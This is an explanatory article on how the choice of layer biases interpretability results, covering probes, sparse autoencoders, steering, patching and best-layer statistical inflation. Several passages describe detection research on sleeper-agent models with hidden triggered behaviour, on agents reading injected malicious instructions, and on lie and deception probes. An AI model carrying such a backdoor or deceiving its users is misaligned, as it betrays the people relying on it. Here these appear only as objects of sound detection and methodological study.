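# Layer choice as a hidden researcher degree of freedom in interpretability claims

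## What a layer is, and why a researcher has to choose one

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by studying the numbers inside it, called activations. The network computes these in a stack of similar processing blocks called layers, and many common methods examine one layer at a time. A researcher using one of these methods to study whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, or what inside it leads to a refusal, has to pick a layer. There is rarely only one reasonable choice. In a 32-layer model, layers 12, 14 and 19 may all be sensible places to look, but they can give different answers.

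Psychologists use the term "researcher degree of freedom" for a defensible choice that could have been made differently and changed the result. Layer choice is one, and it is unusually hard for readers to see.

### How a transformer carries information through its layers

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other large language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The layers then revise these vectors one after another. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, while the smaller open models that researchers often study have a few dozen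 or fewer. To compare models of different sizes, researchers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number divided by the total, so layer 14 of 32 has a relative depth of about 0.44.

A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP). The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's vector to another's. In models that write text, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates it with transforming features and retrieving facts.

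Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Write h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) for what that layer's attention heads add and F(ℓ) for what its feed-forward part adds. Then, leaving out a rescaling step,

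h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

and, following the sum back to the token's starting vector h(0),

h(ℓ) = h(0) + A(1) + F(1) + … + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ).

This sum largely explains why many layers can look like the right one. Whatever layer 8 adds is still in the total at layers 9, 15 and 30 unless a later layer cancels it, and the streams at layers 14 and 15 differ by only two terms. So a researcher who can read a property at one layer can often read it at several.

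It may look different at different layers, though. Lincroft and colleagues give an example using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step at an intermediate layer to see which words the vector is closest to. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the closest word for the token "Tower" at layer 20 was "France", with "Paris" third. They add that a word that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the end.

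The layer may also not be the right unit to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. Engineers build networks from these components, but the computation a researcher wants to study may be spread across many of them. Researchers usually have no theory that determines which layer to examine, so the choice is left to them.

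### Four methods, and where each needs a layer

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, saves the activations at one layer, and fits weights that predict the label from them. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger switches on. MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged the final-token activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and used the difference between the averages as a detector direction. The detector's AUROC was above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The direction is specific to one layer, and the researchers compared several layers. A high score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model later uses it.

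A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained without labels. It learns to represent activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the original activations from those features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They have to choose a layer before training, because an SAE usually learns the activations of one component at one layer, and studying another layer requires another SAE. Some teams have published trained SAEs, which saves others the training, but users still have to choose among them. According to Barez and colleagues, the middle layers of the residual stream are the best studied. Some methods span several layers, but they need much more compute.

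Steering changes the model's behaviour while it runs. The researcher adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at a layer, so that h(ℓ) becomes h(ℓ) + αv. A common choice for v is again a difference of averages, for instance between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. The researcher chooses a layer twice, once to compute the vector and once to add it, but often uses the same one for both. In a well-known study of refusal, which Barez and colleagues also discuss, Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and over the token positions after the user's instruction to find the vector that worked best.

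In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In Lincroft and colleagues' worked example, a source prompt about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris" and a target prompt about the Colosseum leads to "Rome". The researcher runs the target prompt again, but overwrites the vector at one layer and one token with the vector from the source run. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied vector was enough to change the answer. One patch at one layer shows little about the other layers, so in practice researchers do a layer sweep, repeating the patch at every layer and often at every token.

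A researcher who sweeps over the layers instead of picking one still has to decide how to measure the change in output and how to build the contrasting prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied these details and found that in several settings they led to quite different accounts of which components matter.

### How many places there are to look

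A layer is only part of the location a researcher has to choose. The full location, or site, consists of a layer, a component within it and a token position. Suppose the claim is that a 32-layer model represents whether a statement is true. The researcher could probe the residual stream, the attention output or the feed-forward output. There are also at least four reasonable ways to handle tokens: use the last token, use the token that names the statement's subject, average the activations over all tokens, or score every token and keep the highest score. That makes at least 32 × 3 × 4 = 384 possible sites for one claim.

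The count could easily be higher. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, separates out the state of the residual stream between a layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Counting this state as a fourth component brings the total to 512. If each layer has 32 attention heads and the researcher counts each head as a separate component, alongside the residual stream and the feed-forward output, the total is 4,352.

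Some of these 384 options are less sensible than others. Few people would look for the truth of a sentence in the residual stream after layer 1, when attention has moved information between positions only once. Excluding half of the options would still leave 192, though. Overlap matters more, because neighbouring layers share most of their contents, so the options are far from independent tries. That makes a lucky result less likely, but the best of many layers can still look better than it is.

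The site is one of several decisions a researcher makes. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* calculates that, in a generic study, five decisions with five justifiable options each give 3,125 ways to analyse the same data.

### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

The worry about such choices comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and what to control for. Researchers commonly try a few alternatives and report the one that worked. To show how this can produce false findings, they ran an experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control tune. The Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half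 younger, by date of birth, at p = .040.

Simmons and colleagues also simulated the effect on data containing only noise. Four ordinary freedoms (using two outcome measures instead of one, adding participants after looking at the results, choosing whether to include gender in the analysis, and dropping one of three conditions) each raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%. Together they raised it to 60.7%. This can happen in good faith, and they blame ambiguity about the right decision, combined with the wish for a result. For example, they found that published papers on reaction times had counted responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. No cut-off was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them, and could justify choosing layer 12, 14 or 19 in much the same way.

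Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, made a subtler point that matters more here, which is that even a single analysis can have the same problem as fishing. They thought that talk of "fishing" had misled researchers who ran only one analysis into feeling safe. In their notation, T(y; φ) is a test on data y with analytic choices φ. A researcher who fixes φ in advance gets a valid p-value. One who runs many versions and reports the best is fishing. In the third case, T(y; φ(y)), the researcher runs only one test, but its details depend on the data, so different data would have led to a different test.

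The choice of layer can take the place of φ. A team sees in a rough plot of its data that the two classes separate well around layer 14, and runs one careful analysis there. Had the plot looked better at layer 19, the team would have analyzed that layer instead, and would have had a good reason (perhaps an earlier paper that used the same relative depth). A p-value for layer 14 assumes that the team would have tested layer 14 however the data had come out, which is false even though the team didn't search across layers.

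Following precedent does not fully justify a researcher's choice. Gelman and Loken discuss two studies of the menstrual cycle published in the same journal in the same year. One treated days 6 to 14 as the fertile period and compared them with all other days. The other used days 7 to 14 and compared them only with days 17 to 25. The first team called its window standard practice, but the field evidently had more than one standard, and with different data either team could have chosen the other's window.

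They also say that multiplicity is not a huge problem where the real differences are large, the samples are large and the measurements are clean. Some interpretability results meet these conditions. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on thousands of fresh examples, there is no reason to suspect that the result is a fluke of layer choice. A two-point gain over a baseline, measured on a few dozen prompts, could much more easily be one.

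### The layer as a setting and the layer as a finding

A layer can be a setting in an experiment or the finding itself. In "we probed layer 14", the layer is a setting the researchers chose in order to test a claim about the model. But "the behaviour is computed in late layers" is a claim about the layers themselves.

When a researcher picks a layer as a setting for the analysis, the claim may hold only at that layer, or its score may partly result from how the layer was selected. A researcher who reports the layer as a finding has usually tested every layer, but another decision in the analysis may have changed which layers were identified. When *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis of one model on one task, the two most common conclusions placed the behaviour in early layers (41.1% of analyses) and in late layers (28.5%).

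Researchers can also mistake their choice of layer for a finding. Suppose a team picks layer 14 because its probe scored highest there, then writes in the discussion that the model represents truth in its middle layers. Picking the layer this way is ordinary tuning, but the probe score alone cannot support that claim about how the model works. Barez and colleagues note that for probes and steering vectors, "localisation" usually just means finding the layer or token where the method is most effective. They also warn that even a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

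### Why the choice is hidden

A published paper may give the layer as a single number in an appendix, such as "layer 14". Readers can't tell from that number whether the researcher chose the layer based on a theory, out of habit, after a quick look at a plot or through a full search over 384 sites. A researcher may also hardly think of the search as a search, because one pass of the model over the data produces the activations at every layer, and fitting 32 simple probes to them is quick. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes the same combination of easy reruns and weak reporting norms in studies that treat language models as experimental subjects, where many of the choices "leave no visible trace in published work".

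When a paper reports results at several layers, readers can see how much the choice of layer affects them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested interpretability methods on models trained to have known quirks, and an appendix compares the results by layer. The logit lens picked up almost nothing at layer 7 of a 16-layer model but often did far better at layers 14 and 15. Steering worked better at the middle layer than at later layers for one family of models, and worse for another. Earlier work had concentrated on the middle layer, and a reader who saw only the layer 7 results would have concluded that the logit lens was close to useless on these models.

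## How papers settle on a layer and what they report about it

Some researchers fix a depth before they see any results. Many run the analysis at every layer and keep the best one, as measured by the outcome itself, by cross-validation on the training data, or by how far a probe beats a copy trained on shuffled labels. People who work with SAEs often use the layers that already have a trained SAE. These rules fail in different ways because they use different information.

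### A depth fixed beforehand

A researcher can decide in advance to use the middle or last layer, usually because an earlier paper did. This choice doesn't depend on the data, so the result can't benefit from a lucky search over layers. But if the method works poorly at that layer, the weak result looks like a fact about the model, as the logit lens's result at layer 7 did in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

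How much worse a probe performs at a fixed depth varies a lot. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared always probing the last layer with probing the best single layer, using true and false statements and seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The best layer was 64 to 80% of the way through the network at every size, and with 100,000 labelled examples it lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found little or no loss from using one fixed layer per model, which the researchers then checked against a sweep of ten. Averaged over three probing tasks, their layer was the best of the ten in Llama, and within 0.004 AUROC of the best in Qwen and Gemma. Scores hardly changed from three-eighths of the depth upward, so most of the layers they could have chosen would have worked about as well.

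A relative depth that works in one model may not work in another. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which tests probes for detecting hallucinations, the median best layer was 19 of 28 (68% of the depth) in the smallest Qwen3 model and 53 or 57 of 64 (83% or 89%) in the largest, depending on the token position. A team that applied the 68% figure to the largest model would have probed it at about layer 44, some ten layers too early. Counting from the end worked better, since the best layer was 7 to 11 layers from the end in all three models tested. The best depth also varied by dataset. At one token position, the median was 58% for general trivia and 83% for medical questions.

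Researchers sometimes keep a layer they know to be poor so that a comparison stays controlled. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two language models, MDLM and SEDD, that have the same architecture but different training objectives. Steering worked best at layers 5 to 7 in MDLM, so the researchers used those layers in both models. In SEDD, steering at those layers changed the share of outputs with the target property by 38.8 percentage points, compared with 90.8 at layers 8 to 10. The researchers reasonably argue that using different layers for each model would make it impossible to separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the layer. But the shared layers are MDLM's best, so the comparison may favour MDLM.

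### The best layer of a sweep

The most direct way to choose a layer is to try them all and keep the one where the method works best. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steers models towards explaining things by analogy, tunes the layer this way for each of 14 models. The researchers computed a steering vector at every layer, tried it on 100 development prompts, and kept the layer with the best combined score on three measures. They also noticed that the chosen layers tended to be where the vector stops changing much from one layer to the next, but they did not use this to select them.

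A sweep like this is useful to people who want to apply the method, but the best layer's score is probably inflated by some luck on those 100 prompts. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes most of this bias. The score still measures how well steering works after tuning, which may be far better than it works at an ordinary layer.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains probes to detect whether an AI agent has read a malicious instruction hidden in the material it was working on. It picks the best layer using the same held-out examples that produce the reported score. The paper states that this score measures the strongest signal available at any layer, not the performance of a layer-selection procedure. It advises anyone deploying such a probe to choose the layer on a small separate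 set of labelled attacks and then fix it. The distinction is sensible, but a reader who sees only the best AUROC could easily miss it.

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) chose a layer in two stages. The paper's probes try to predict a model's errors beyond what its own confidence reveals, and their score is a correlation. Carmichael first trained one probe at every layer using a single random seed, then shortlisted the four highest-scoring layers within the first 80% of the network, plus the highest-scoring layer overall if it was deeper. In the second stage, Carmichael trained probes with seven new seeds at each shortlisted layer and chose the layer with the highest average score.

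New seeds guard against a probe scoring well because of lucky starting weights, but not against luck in the evaluation text, which is the same in both stages. Carmichael therefore also reports that the top three layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model, and that scores on a separate test split changed by 4.3% on average, usually downwards. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236. These differences are too small to affect the paper's main contrasts, such as 0.263 for one 3-billion-parameter model against 0.091 for another. A claim about which layer is best would be less reliable. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the peak was at layer 8 with seven seeds and at layer 11 in a separate run with twenty, with almost the same score (0.288 and 0.282).

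### Cross-validation on the training data

A researcher can also choose the layer without using the evaluation data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in a 32-layer Llama model. At each layer, they ran five-fold cross-validation on the training data, keeping matched pairs of examples together so that no probe was trained on one member of a pair and tested on the other. They chose the layer with the highest average AUROC, taking the earliest if there was a tie. They chose the layers for steering separately, by the size of the steering effect on training transcripts.

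The evaluation scores can't influence this choice, but the kind of probe and the training data can. Bajwa and Poesio ran the sweep with difference-of-averages probes only, so they tested their logistic-regression probes at a layer chosen for the other kind, which they call a mild bias. The training data matters because cross-validation finds the layer that best separates the training pairs, and that layer may not work best on other data. Their deception probes separated the training pairs almost perfectly, but the best of them reached only 0.706 on a test where the model plays characters with a reason to lie.

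Taking the earliest layer also affects the results. The rule gave layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the best layer moves later as the behaviour gets more complex. But for deception, the score was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. A rule that took the deepest layer within 0.004 of the maximum would have put deception at layer 20, and might have moved the other two later. Layer 12 is a good place to probe for deception, but it is weaker evidence of where the model represents deception, because the choice partly reflects how they broke a near-tie.

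### Probe selectivity against shuffled labels

High accuracy at a layer may come from something other than the property of interest. If 92% of the examples belong to one class, a probe that always names that class is right 92% of the time. One remedy is to train a second, identical probe on shuffled labels and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with shuffled labels.

*CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to pick layers for a study of how parliamentary language has changed since 1803. It compared three candidate layers in each of four language models, at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the depth, and chose one per model. Each layer's score was its selectivity averaged over five languages and four aspects of language, from word forms to the speaker's purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B the three candidates scored 0.278, 0.280 and 0.273, so layer 16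 was chosen by a margin of 0.002. The widest margin in any of the models was 0.026. The chosen layers were 9, 16, 20 and 10, at relative depths between about a quarter and a half.

Bhatia and colleagues fixed these layers before computing any historical results, so they could not have picked the layer that gave the most appealing findings about parliaments. Averaging selectivity across tasks still introduces a subtler bias. Selectivity can't rise far on a task where one class dominates, such as the purpose of Polish speeches, where accuracy was 0.96 and selectivity only 0.14. Tasks with many balanced classes, such as a speech's policy topic, can therefore influence the average more. Because the margins are so thin, the researchers reasonably conclude that the candidate layers were about equally good. The historical findings could still differ between layer 8 and layer 16, since the rule scored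 probes on present-day questions about sentences and did not test the trends over time.

### Whatever layers have a public SAE

Many researchers use published SAEs and study only the layers those SAEs cover. This seems to be the least biased rule, because somebody else chose the layers for reasons unrelated to the study. But researchers often still have to choose among the published layers, and the effect may be strongest at a layer that has no published SAE.

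McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) faced both problems in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models ordinary questions while using an SAE feature to push them towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this and gave a better answer in 3.8% of responses, while four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%.

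They aimed to steer every model at about 60% of its depth. For Gemma-2-27B, the public collection had SAEs only at layers 10, 22 and 34. They ran everything at layers 22 and 34 (47.8% and 73.9% of the depth) and kept layer 22 because it showed more of the effect. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the only SAE came from layer 50 (62.5%), close to the target. They took the feature directions from that SAE but added them at layer 33 (41.3%) because the results there were better and easier to interpret. They acknowledge that choosing a layer after the fact for its favourable results could introduce bias, but say they settled on layer 33 before running the main ablation experiments.

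The choice of layer for Gemma does little harm. Layer 22 is slightly closer to the 60% target than layer 34, so a rule of using the nearest available SAE would have selected the same layer. Choosing the layer that shows more of the effect also raises Gemma's figure, which narrows the headline contrast between Llama and the smaller models.

The layer choice for Llama is harder to dismiss. Layer 50 met the depth target and matched the SAE. Moving to layer 33 gave up both for a stronger result, and Llama is the one model whose result stands out. The account of layer selection describes comparing layers only for Llama and Gemma-2-27B, so the other three models might also have restarted more often at a shallower layer. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this could happen because steering earlier leaves the model more layers in which to correct the disturbance.

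The effect clearly exists in Llama. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering across the models they tested. When they replaced the SAE features with directions computed from Wikipedia articles, Llama's restart rate was 3.6%, so the mismatch between SAE and layer does not explain the result. But they added those directions at layer 33 too, so it is still unclear how much of the gap between models comes from the layer.

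### When the rule gives a strange answer

A rule set in advance can still select a layer that the researcher finds implausible. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight lie-detection probes from earlier work with one of their own. For each probe, they set aside part of its training data for validation and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on that part, taking the earliest if layers tied. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, this rule mostly selected layers between 18 and 34, but it selected layers 4 and 5 for two probes designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

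The RepE probe is trained on true statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the Self-Description probe on the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" These contrasts may be easy to separate at almost any layer, in which case preferring the earliest layer would select a very shallow one. Von Klinski and colleagues replaced layers 4 and 5 with 22 and 36, where the two probes did best on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. They say this gives the probes an advantage, and note that the probes' original designers chose layers in a similar way. They also published the scores at both the original and replacement layers.

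| Probe and layer | Persona, own prompt | Persona, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| RepE, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Self-Description, layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Self-Description, layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

All the scores are AUROCs for telling true answers from false ones. In the first two columns, the false answers come from a model playing someone like a flat-earther. In the "shared prompt" column, every answer, true or false, follows the persona's prompt, while in the other column each answer keeps the prompt that produced it. In the last three columns, the true answer is the less likely one, contradicts what the persona believes, or breaks a formatting instruction.

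At the early layers most of the scores are close to 0.5, so a reader would conclude that these probes detect very little. At the later layers, RepE does well on the easiest test (0.862) but ranks the answers mostly backwards when the true one breaks an instruction (0.170). That pattern supports one of the paper's main claims, that many lie detectors confuse honesty with obedience. At layer 4 the same probe scores 0.520 on the instruction-breaking test, which gives the claim no support. The "advantage" was also mixed, since the move to layer 22 raised two of RepE's scores and lowered three.

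Keeping layers 4 and 5 would not have been neutral either. The researchers were proposing a rival probe, and they would have been comparing it with versions of other people's probes that they had reason to think were broken. But they overrode the rule because its answer looked odd, and they brought in new data for only two of the probes. If the rule had given layer 15, they would probably have left it alone. This is the forking path that Gelman and Loken describe, and a researcher in this position can't avoid it by doing nothing. Publishing both sets of scores was the best response, because it lets readers see that the main ranking does not depend on the choice. The new probe scored 0.976 with the shared prompt, and neither of the two probes with changed layers passed 0.66 at either layer.

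### A threshold that moves the layer

Selection rules often contain smaller choices, such as a threshold that a layer must meet to be considered. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested how much one such threshold mattered. They defined a "sentiment direction" d(S) as the average difference in activations between pleased and annoyed messages in a set S, scaled to length 1. To check whether different examples give the same direction, they randomly split the topics into two halves, S and S′, 100 times and averaged d(S)·d(S′). An average of 1 means the two halves always give the same direction, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated on average.

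They used ten topics to find the layer with the highest agreement and the other fifteen to measure agreement at that layer. A layer qualified only if the sentiment direction had an overlap below 0.15 with a direction for sentence length. Without this limit, the selected layer for Yoruba text in the AfroLlama model was layer 2, with an agreement of 0.943. The overlap with sentence length there was 0.997, so the reproducible "sentiment" direction was almost entirely a measure of message length.

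A limit of 0.10 or 0.20 would have been as easy to defend as 0.15. Said and colleagues tried 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 on all 24 combinations of four models, three languages and two ways of handling tokens. In 16 combinations, the chosen layer stayed the same. In the other eight, all in Hausa or Yoruba, either the layer changed or no layer qualified at some limits. For one Yoruba combination in AfroLlama, no layer qualified at 0.10, layer 27 was chosen at 0.15, and layer 14 at 0.20. For Hausa in the largest Gemma model, with activations averaged over tokens, raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.25 changed the choice from layer 16 to layer 45.

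That jump of 29 layers changed the agreement only from 0.531 to 0.557. Changing the layer moved the score by at most about 0.1 in any of the eight combinations. The researchers also redrew the split between selection and evaluation topics twenty times, which selected as few as two different layers in one combination and as many as thirteen in others. Yet with the last token, agreement was highest in English, then Hausa, then Yoruba in all 77 comparisons they could complete. So the study's conclusion about languages is much more stable than its choice of layers, and a claim that Hausa sentiment "lives at layer 16" would have depended on a threshold.

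### What a reader needs to know

A reader can't judge a choice of layer without the list of candidates. Choosing layer 22 after trying all 46 layers is different from choosing it when only three had a public SAE. The list should include layers the researcher tried and dropped, such as layer 34 in Gemma.

The rule for choosing a layer needs to be complete enough for someone else to apply it and get the same layer, including any depth limit, threshold or way of breaking ties. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows why ties matter. On a bracket-matching task, every model the researchers trained reached perfect probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer was whichever one the software happened to return. The researchers reported every layer except when they had to name one, and then they took the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. It also helps to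 know whether the rule came before the results, which a dated record can establish.

Readers also need to know which data the rule used, and whether the reported score comes from the same data. Choosing the layer also adds uncertainty to the score. Said and colleagues computed their confidence intervals with the layer held fixed, and they state that the intervals leave out this uncertainty. Most intervals around a "best layer" score leave it out too, usually without a warning.

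Finally, a paper can report the full curve of scores over layers. A flat curve means the choice of layer hardly affected the score, while a lone spike is a reason for suspicion. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) plots probe scores by layer for seven models. In one of them, Pythia-410M, the probe detected hallucinations best at layer 0, before the model has done any processing. The researchers warn that this may be an error in how they extracted the activations. A table giving only the best AUROC for each model would have hidden this result. Anyone who has run a sweep already has these numbers and can publish them by adding one figure to an appendix.

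## Why the best of many layers looks better than it is

A curve of scores over layers has a highest point even when every layer is equally good. Each measured score combines the layer's true score with some error from the particular examples in the test set, and the error has usually raised the score of the top layer. Reporting that score therefore tends to overstate how good the layer is. In recent studies, the overstatement ranges from almost nothing to nearly 0.2 AUROC.

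### The arithmetic of the maximum

Suppose a team trains a probe at each layer of a 32-layer model, and the true AUROC is 0.70 at every layer. The test set is finite, so each measured score misses the true one by a random error. Say this error has a standard deviation of 0.02, which is about right for a test set with 340 examples of each class. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from layer to layer, the expected score of the best layer is

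E[best] = μ + σ × m(n)

Here μ is the true score, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 32 draws, m(n) is about 2.07, so the expected best score is 0.70 + 0.02 × 2.07, or about 0.741, even though the true score at every layer is only 0.70. A better probe with a true AUROC of 0.72, tested at one layer fixed beforehand, would probably score lower than this one.

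The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, since m(n) is 1.63 for 12 layers and only about 3.25 for 1,024 attention heads. Test set size matters more, because σ shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With 85 examples per class, σ is about 0.04 and the expected best of 32 layers is 0.783. With 5,400 per class, σ is about 0.005 and the expected best is 0.710.

The bias from picking the highest-scoring layer is largest when many layers are equally good or nearly so. If one layer had a true AUROC of 0.80 and the rest 0.70, errors of 0.02 would almost never change which layer scored highest, and its score would be almost unbiased.

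Significance tests have the same problem. At a 5% threshold, a layer with no information about the property has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of 32 such layers passes is 0.95³², or about 19%, so a team that tests all of them has about an 81% chance of finding at least one "significant" layer. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.16%.

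### What neighbouring layers share

Errors at different layers are correlated, for two reasons. Researchers usually test every layer on the same examples, so an ambiguous or mislabelled example lowers the score at every layer. Neighbouring layers also share most of the contents of the residual stream, so probes trained on them tend to make the same mistakes.

To see what this does to the inflation, split each error into a part that all layers share and a part specific to one layer. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the shared part has a variance of ρσ² and the specific part (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves the whole curve up or down and can't change which layer is highest. Only the specific part inflates the maximum, so

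E[best] = μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

With ρ = 0.9, the expected best score among the 32 layers is 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.316 × 2.07, or about 0.713, so the inflation falls by two-thirds. The chance of at least one false positive among 32 one-sided tests also falls, from 81% to about 15%.

| Candidates | Expected best, independent errors | Expected best, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.717 | 0.705 |
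| 12 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 32 | 0.741 | 0.713 |
| 384 | 0.759 | 0.719 |
| 1,024 | 0.765 | 0.721 |

(The true AUROC is 0.70 for every candidate, and σ is 0.02.)

The shared error remains, however. In the correlated case its standard deviation is about 0.019, so the whole curve may easily be 0.02 too high or too low. This matters more than the 0.013 that comes from selection.

Neighbouring layers such as 14 and 15 are much more correlated than distant ones such as 3 and 30, so a chance rise at layer 14 will usually show up at 13 and 15 as well. The resulting bump looks more convincing than a lone spike, even though the three layers are not independent evidence.

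### An EEG study that measured the cost

The clearest measurement comes from models of brain recordings instead of language. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, tested five public models and one of their own on EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. They trained a probe at each stage of each model and compared two ways of choosing the stage, one using separate validation data and the other using the test data itself. They call the difference the selection penalty:

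π = max over s of M_test(s) − M_test(ŝ)

M_test(s) is the test score at stage s, and ŝ is the stage with the best validation score. The penalty can't be negative, because the maximum is taken over stages that include ŝ.

Jeon and colleagues calculated π in 36 cases, covering six models on three datasets, once with trained weights and once with random weights. Choosing on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In ten cases π was zero, because the stage with the best validation score also had the best test score.

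The penalty also changed some conclusions about whether an intermediate layer holds more information than the output layer, a question researchers often ask. If they choose the best layer on test data, it can never score below the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates. In nine of the 36 cases, the stage chosen on test data beat the output stage, but the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below it. For the LuMamba model on a dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease, the difference went from +0.006 to −0.139. In 11 cases, an intermediate stage still had a real advantage when chosen on validation data.

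Most of the average penalty comes from that one dataset. The published penalties average 0.075 for the Alzheimer's data, which have 159 five-second test recordings, and 0.016 and 0.011 for the two datasets of imagined movements, which have 1,152 and 2,600. The formula for the maximum predicts this pattern, but the 159 Alzheimer's recordings also come from only four people. A stage that works best for the people in the validation set may work less well for four others, so some of the penalty is a true difference in performance rather than luck. The selection penalty combines the two, so it measures how much the choice of data matters and gives an upper estimate of pure statistical bias.

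### Language models where the bias was small

Studies of language models have found a much smaller effect. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, from 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested 12 evenly spaced layers per model, with about 800 examples per task. For each task, they compared accuracy at the best layer with accuracy at a layer chosen on other parts of the data. The difference, averaged over models, was between 0.001 and 0.019.

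Acharya and colleagues had a particular reason to check for this inflation. Their main finding is that some of the information they probe for grows with model size, and larger models usually have more layers. An early version of the study probed every fourth layer, which gave larger models more chances at a high score and might have made them look better for that reason alone. They therefore switched to probing 12 layers in every model. Before collecting the data, they also decided to restate the early results if the inflation exceeded 0.03 and rose with depth. The inflation did not exceed 0.03 or rise with depth.

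Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a similarly small effect for probes that detect false answers. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. When they repeated the analysis with selection and testing more strictly separated, no estimate changed by more than 0.010.

| Data | Examples scored | Inflation |
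|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's EEG (Jeon and colleagues) | 159 | 0.075 on average |
| Imagined movement EEG, four kinds (Jeon and colleagues) | 1,152 | 0.016 on average |
| Imagined movement EEG, two kinds (Jeon and colleagues) | 2,600 | 0.011 on average |
| Spelling (Acharya and colleagues) | about 800 | 0.001 to 0.019 |
| False answers (Lee and colleagues) | 4,135 to 20,000 | at most 0.010 |

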